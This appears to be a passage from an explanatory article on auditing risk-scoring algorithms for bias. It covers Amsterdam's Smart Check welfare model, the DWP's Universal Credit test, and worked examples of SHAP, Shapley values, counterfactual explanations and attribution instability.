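Amsterdam's officials hoped to avoid such failures when they began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The officials wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people and be right more often. They projected it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

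Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues had fitted to pneumonia records. Its 15 inputs included applicants' assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, but not their sex, age or nationality.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with these data. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

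Officials next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows four ways to compare the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
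| Flagged, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

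### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose officials labelled 40 of 100 applicants with a Western nationality as worth investigating, and 60 of 100 with a non-Western nationality. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 such cases. The remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, so nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

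After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. It also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not looked for bias against parents.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included people on benefits, asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and in mid-2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model.

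The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. Its bias also reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

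### Correcting a model but not its labels

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many applicants because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, which made its cut-off too low. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot was fairly small, and the new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data.

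The labels may also have contributed. Investigators decided which flags were wrong. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have confirmed more of the flags against those applicants, and Dutch applicants would have made up a larger share of the flags recorded as wrong. The city's figures for caseworkers have the same pattern, but cannot be used to determine whether biased labeling is the cause.

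Officials' biased judgements can also hide a model's unfairness. The original model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and officials considered 177 of those flags wrong. If a fifth of the other 353 were also wrong, the model would have wrongly flagged 248 of every 1,000, or 25%, almost twice the rate for Dutch applicants.

Reweighting cannot correct wrong labels because it gives the same weight to everyone in a group who was labeled worth investigating. An applicant who hid savings and one whom an official misjudged each count as 0.83 of a case. Telling them apart requires re-examining the cases with better evidence. The city made the model meet its chosen measure of fairness on one set of applications, but it did not find out which labels were wrong.

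### Britain's test on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people with low incomes, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026). The department says that staff will make all the decisions. That is a limited safeguard, since DUO's staff also made the final selection and increased the bias.

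The previous month, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the results were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures by protected characteristic.

The reply is consistent with the test, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not a fraud investigation. But a model can still select some groups for review more often than other groups with the same risk. To detect this, the DWP would need to compare selection rates and review results by group, and to know how often the claims that the model did not select were incorrect.

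### The case for risk models and for random checks

Officials can reasonably argue that the alternatives to a risk model are also flawed. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had found them biased in its own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision also had consequences for fairness. A model at least applies the same rule to everyone, and auditors can test it before it affects anyone. The city also argued in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of algorithms, that better targeting would spare people needless investigations.

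Choosing people at random gives everyone the same chance of being checked, but most of those checks find nothing. DUO found misuse in 3.6% of its random checks in 2014, compared with 38.9% of the checks it targeted using the formula and staff selection. At those rates, finding 100 cases would take about 2,800 random checks, of which about 2,700 would find nothing, or 260 targeted checks, of which about 160 would find nothing. This comparison does not show how much the formula helped, because staff also selected the students.

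Random checks are useful mainly for testing an agency's assumptions, because they show how common misuse is among people whom officials would normally ignore. DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017 gave too little support for using education or age as criteria. Distance was significantly linked to misuse, but mainly in particular ranges. DUO's ordinary records could not test these criteria, because the formula and staff had already used them to decide whom to check.

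The samples need to be large. DUO's 2014 sample contained 387 students, of whom about 14 had misused the grant. If the sample resembled all grant holders, about 85 of the students had a non-European background, and at the average rate only three of them would have misused it. An analyst would need about 750 students from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%.

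An agency could target most of its checks but choose a fixed share at random, then train and test its model on the results of the random checks. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an expert commission considered random samples alongside profiling in Rotterdam. The commission accepted profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions but judged the city's type of model too complex to explain.

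Random selection does not make investigators' judgements more accurate. Officials would still need to record fraud separately from honest mistakes and apply the same standard of proof to every group. Otherwise, a model trained on random checks could learn to treat people who struggle with forms as likely fraudsters.

### What the EU AI Act asks about biased data

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how providers should do this or how much effort is enough. They propose a set of measurements, including how accurately a model can predict a protected attribute from the other inputs.

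Providers often lack the data for such measurements. European privacy law restricts the collection of information on ethnicity, so DUO had to ask Statistics Netherlands for figures on students' origins. The AI Act contains an exception for sensitive data that are "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. But Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues warn in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that it is still unclear how this exception fits with privacy law.

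Holstege and colleagues tested a method that does not need data on protected attributes. A program starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which risk ratings vary most. It then tests whether the clusters' ratings really differ, using data that was not used for the splitting. In DUO's 2014 data, the program found three clusters. The formula had rated 50% of the students in one cluster high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. That cluster contained 16% of all the students. Using the national statistics, the researchers estimated that 41% of the students in it had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

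Auditors can use the method to decide where to look, but they could not have found the link to migration from the clusters alone. They also could not use the method to tell whether the high ratings were wrong, because DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the 2014 and 2019 data.

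## 2016–2026: explanation tools as detectors of discrimination

An auditor who finds that a model rates one group as riskier than another will want to know which inputs are responsible. These are easy to see in a short formula like the one the Dutch student finance agency used, but not in a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. Since about 2016, researchers have developed tools that explain such models by changing the inputs and recording how the predictions change. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It performs feature attribution, which means it scores how much each input contributed to a prediction.

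### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP relies on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs take the place of the players, and the payout is the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. The analyst reveals the person's inputs one at a time, notes how much the expected prediction changes with each, and averages the changes over every possible order. In symbols, the share of input j is

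φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) lists four requirements that only the Shapley value formula meets. The shares add up to the whole payout, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and two players who always change it equally get the same share. If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

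Suppose a bank's model sets credit limits from income and postcode:

limit = $10,000 + $6,000 if income is high + $4,000 if the postcode is in the North

Half of the customers have high incomes and half live in the North, so the average limit is $15,000. A high-income customer in the South gets $16,000, which is $1,000 above average.

If the analyst reveals her income first, the expected limit rises from $15,000 to $18,000, and revealing her postcode then lowers it to $16,000. If the analyst reveals her postcode first, the limit falls to $13,000, and revealing her income then raises it to $16,000. In both orders, income adds $3,000 and postcode subtracts $2,000.

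### Two ways to fill in a missing input

This calculation treated an unknown postcode as equally likely to be in the North or the South, whatever the customer's income. But suppose that 80% of high-income customers live in the North and 80% of low-income customers live in the South. The analyst could then draw the missing input only from customers who share the known one. The two versions are

independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

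conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where f is the model, x_S are the person's known inputs and X_rest are the unknown ones.

In the conditional version, learning that the customer has a high income raises the expected limit to $19,200, because a customer with a high income probably lives in the North. Learning only that she lives in the South lowers it to $11,200. Averaged over the two orders, income now adds $4,500 and postcode subtracts $3,500. The model and the customer are the same, but her postcode appears to lower her limit by $1,500 more than before.

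The choice also determines whether a protected attribute can be given any credit when it is not an input to the model. Suppose a second bank sets limits by postcode alone, at $20,000 in the North and $10,000 in the South. Half of its customers belong to a minority. Of these, 80% live in the South, while 80% of the majority live in the North. An auditor adds group membership to the list of inputs and examines a minority customer in the South, whose limit is $5,000 below average.

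| How the auditor fills in missing inputs | Share of postcode | Share of group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | −$5,000 | $0 |
| Conditionally | −$3,500 | −$1,500 |

Group membership gets zero in the first row because changing it never changes the limit. It gets −$1,500 in the second because knowing that a customer belongs to the minority makes a southern postcode more likely. Neither figure is a test of discrimination, because both would be the same whether the bank chose postcodes to exclude the minority or had a sound business reason for using them.

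In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent draws rather than conditional ones. They point out that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure an input's influence, the analyst should therefore set its value without changing the other inputs. In their simplest example, an algorithm uses only one of two inputs that always have the same value, and conditional draws give half the credit to the unused input.

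Independent draws can create impossible people, such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless because its training data included no one similar. Rozenfeld considers this a lesser problem than crediting inputs that have no influence. Other researchers recommend independent draws for explaining a model and conditional draws for studying patterns in the data.

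### Why an attribution cannot detect a biased label

SHAP values add up to the prediction, so an auditor can average them within each group to see how much each input contributes to the gap between groups. The causal decomposition described earlier instead splits this gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's documentation, explains what the software can miss when used to detect discrimination. It simulates 10,000 borrowers whose true risk of default does not depend on sex, then adds errors to the records. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments.

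| Error in the records | Gap in predicted risk | Input that SHAP links to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women's incomes are under-reported | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Women's defaults are under-reported | None | None |
| Women's defaults are under-reported, and the model also has a shopping score that correlates with sex | Women look safer | Shopping score |

In the first row, SHAP points to the faulty input, but the result would look the same if women really earned less. According to the documentation, SHAP alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second row, the label is biased, but SHAP does not reveal this because the model has no input from which it could infer a borrower's sex. In the third, SHAP points to the shopping score, which contains no recording error.

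The documentation suggests adding sex as an input to separate errors in the label from errors in the other inputs. In a simulation where both women's defaults and their job histories were under-reported, the part of the gap that SHAP had linked to the shopping score moved entirely to sex, while the part linked to job history did not move. The first part therefore came from the under-reported defaults, which are the label, and the second from the under-reported job histories, which are an input. However, this conclusion depends on knowing that men and women are equally likely to default. If women defaulted less often for reasons missing from the data, SHAP would also attribute part of the gap to sex, even with a perfect label.

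The same limit applies to the health algorithm that predicted cost. SHAP could have shown which inputs raised a patient's predicted cost, but not that cost was a poor measure of illness.

### Finding rules for an expert to question

An attribution can still reveal what a model has learned, so that people who know the subject can object to it. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. SHAP shows that the model predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who report more software bugs and a lower chance for those with bigger discounts.

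In the story, colleagues in the business explain both patterns. Customers who need the product use it heavily, so they find and report more bugs. Sales staff offer the biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and a discount slightly increases it. The hidden confounder is how much the customer needs the product. Doctors similarly spotted the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, although in that case the researchers could read the rule directly.

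This kind of review works only when a false pattern looks strange. The model also linked advertising to renewal, which sounds reasonable, but advertising had no effect in the simulation. The model used it as a stand-in for two real causes, how often customers used the product and how recently the company had upgraded it. To test the link, Dillon and colleagues removed the variation in both advertising and renewal that the recorded confounders could predict, and found no evidence that the remaining variation in the two was related (p = 0.85). The test would not have worked for bug reports, because the company had no data on how much customers needed the product.

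Attributions can also show how deleting a protected attribute changes a model. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, describe loan officers who set interest rates by salary and race but ignore ZIP codes. If the officers charge non-white borrowers 2 percentage points more, and race and ZIP code have a correlation of 0.6, a model trained on these decisions without race will charge borrowers in poorer ZIP codes 1.2 points more, and the average racial gap will be 0.72 points. Comparing attributions before and after the deletion shows that ZIP code now affects the interest rate.

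Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other input unchanged. In this example, the resulting model would use only salary. The method assumes no unmeasured confounders. It would also preserve any unfairness in how the officers treated salary.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. The first bank could tell its customer that her limit would have been $20,000 if she had lived in the North. This is often more useful to her than a list of shares, because it shows what she could do or challenge. A counterfactual explanation differs from counterfactual fairness, which accounts for everything else that would change if a person's group were different.

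*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations usually ignore such knock-on effects, for example that a customer who earns more might also move to the North. In the paper's alternative Shapley calculation, setting an input to a value also changes the inputs that depend on it, according to a causal graph that the analyst supplies. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead restricts the order in which the analyst reveals the inputs, so that causes come before their effects. The table applies each method to the first bank's customer.

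| Method | Assumed cause and effect | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, independent draws | None needed | +$3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Ordinary, conditional draws | None stated | +$4,500 | −$3,500 |
| Causal | Income affects postcode | +$3,600 | −$2,600 |
| Asymmetric | Income affects postcode | +$4,200 | −$3,200 |
| Asymmetric | Postcode affects income | +$4,800 | −$3,800 |

In the causal version, $3,000 of income's share is direct and $600 is indirect, through where people can afford to live. The conditional figures are exactly halfway between the last two rows. Rozenfeld's main objection to conditional draws is that they amount to averaging two opposite causal stories, even if neither is true.

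An auditor can also use the asymmetric method to look for unresolved discrimination. In an admissions case like Berkeley's, the auditor would reveal the applicant's department first and gender afterwards. Any credit that gender then receives did not come through the choice of department. The paper tests this on two synthetic admissions datasets, one fair and one unfair. An auditor could not tell them apart using ordinary Shapley values, because gender generally gets some credit in both.

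These variants are only as good as their causal assumptions. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) also reports several cases in which the asymmetric method gave counter-intuitive and arguably incorrect results.

### Manipulation and the coding of variables

A company that wants to hide discrimination can sometimes make the explanations of its model's decisions look innocent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which researchers deliberately made SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, produce explanations that concealed discriminatory behaviour. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no tool that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

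Ordinary choices in preparing data can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they replaced exact ages with age ranges, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of inputs by importance for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

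The measured importance of race depended on how race was coded. Merging White people with Black or Asian people in one category could reduce it to nearly zero. An attribution method cannot measure the effect of a distinction that has been removed from the data, so a low score for race may only mean that someone merged groups the model would have treated differently.

Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each coding in these tests, so part of the change may reflect real differences between the models. But explanations can shift even when the model stays the same. In one example, they changed only how they recorded a person's age for the explanation, and age fell from first to fifth place.

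### When retraining reverses the ranking

Even an honest auditor may get a different answer if the company retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in May 2026 that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can at once match the model it describes, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. They verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

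Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on postcode than on income, and another produces a model that relies more on income. A ranking of the two features that matches each model has to change between them, so it is not stable.

For fairness audits, the consequence is that a test of whether a stand-in for race outranks a legitimate input can amount to a coin flip. Two auditors who each examine one training run would then disagree half the time. This requires three conditions:

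- The two inputs are closely correlated.
- They are about equally important on average across training runs.
- Training involves chance and does not favour either input.

The second condition is strict because, by the paper's formula, a single model has a 50% chance of reversing the average order of two inputs only if they are equally important. The chance falls to 31% if the difference in importance is half the typical variation between runs, and to 16% if the difference equals that variation.

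Some instability is common in practice, but pairs that reverse order in about half the models seem to be much rarer. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. In a closer study of six datasets, the pairs with the smallest differences in importance reversed 18% of the time on average, although the formula predicted 40%. Two measures of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset reversed 48% of the time. In 32,581 records from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of inputs were correlated but none was unstable, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

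The researchers give the example of income and ZIP code, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, the reversals stopped once one input's effect was 1.1 and the other's was 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, two of their simulations gave different results for the same difference in effects, with reversals in 48% of cases in one and none in the other, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. The survey also did not treat stand-ins for protected attributes separately. How often a real fairness audit would meet all three conditions is therefore unknown.

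Even moderate instability in explanations could affect people who are entitled to one. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train at least 25 models, average the importance of each input across them, and report a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. A lender could then say that income and debt were jointly responsible. But for the two tumour measures, the order still reversed 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The reversals disappeared with averages of 50, but this may be because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was only one average to calculate.

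An average attribution is also not always what an individual needs. An attribution can correctly describe one model even if retraining would change the attribution. Someone a bank has rejected needs to know what the bank's actual model did, while a regulator assessing a method of building models may care more about the average.

### An order of checks

An attribution takes the label and the records as given, so it should come near the end of an investigation. Suppose a health service's nurses use a model's predictions of hospital admissions to help them choose patients for home visits. The service wants to know whether this disadvantages patients in group K relative to patients in group J.

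| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients whom nurses visited | 200 | 120 |
| Sick patients found by routine blood tests | 270 | 150 |
| Estimated sick patients, including those without a routine test | 300 | 240 |
| Sick patients whom nurses visited | 180 | 96 |

1. Does the label measure need? The service compares admissions with blood tests and finds that equally sick patients in K go to hospital less often, because they live further away. It therefore uses the blood tests, not admissions, to define who is sick.
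2. Who was measured? Clinics had tested 900 patients in J but only 500 in K. The service tests a random sample of the others and raises its estimates of the number of sick patients to 300 and 240.
3. Which differences should the comparison adjust for? The service draws a causal graph in which age is a confounder and distance from the clinic is a mediator. Distance may be part of how K's patients lose out, so the service adjusts only for age.
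4. Do equally sick patients get equal treatment? Nurses visited 60% of the sick patients in J and 40% of those in K, and the gap is similar at every age. If the service had skipped the second check and all the sick patients whom nurses visited had had a routine test, the shares would have been 67% and 64%, and it might have stopped there.
5. Could a hidden confounder explain the gap? Nurses may favour patients who live alone, which the records leave out. To explain the whole gap, living alone would have to be at least 1.5 times as common among sick patients in J as in K, and would have to make a visit at least 1.5 times as likely. A short survey could test the first of these.
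6. Which inputs contribute to the gap? SHAP shows that missed appointments lower patients' scores, and a counterfactual explanation shows which patients would have ranked high enough for a visit without them. Staff explain that patients in K miss appointments because the clinic is hard to reach.

The service could now remove missed appointments from the model. It would then have to repeat the fourth check, because the new model might use distance from the clinic instead.
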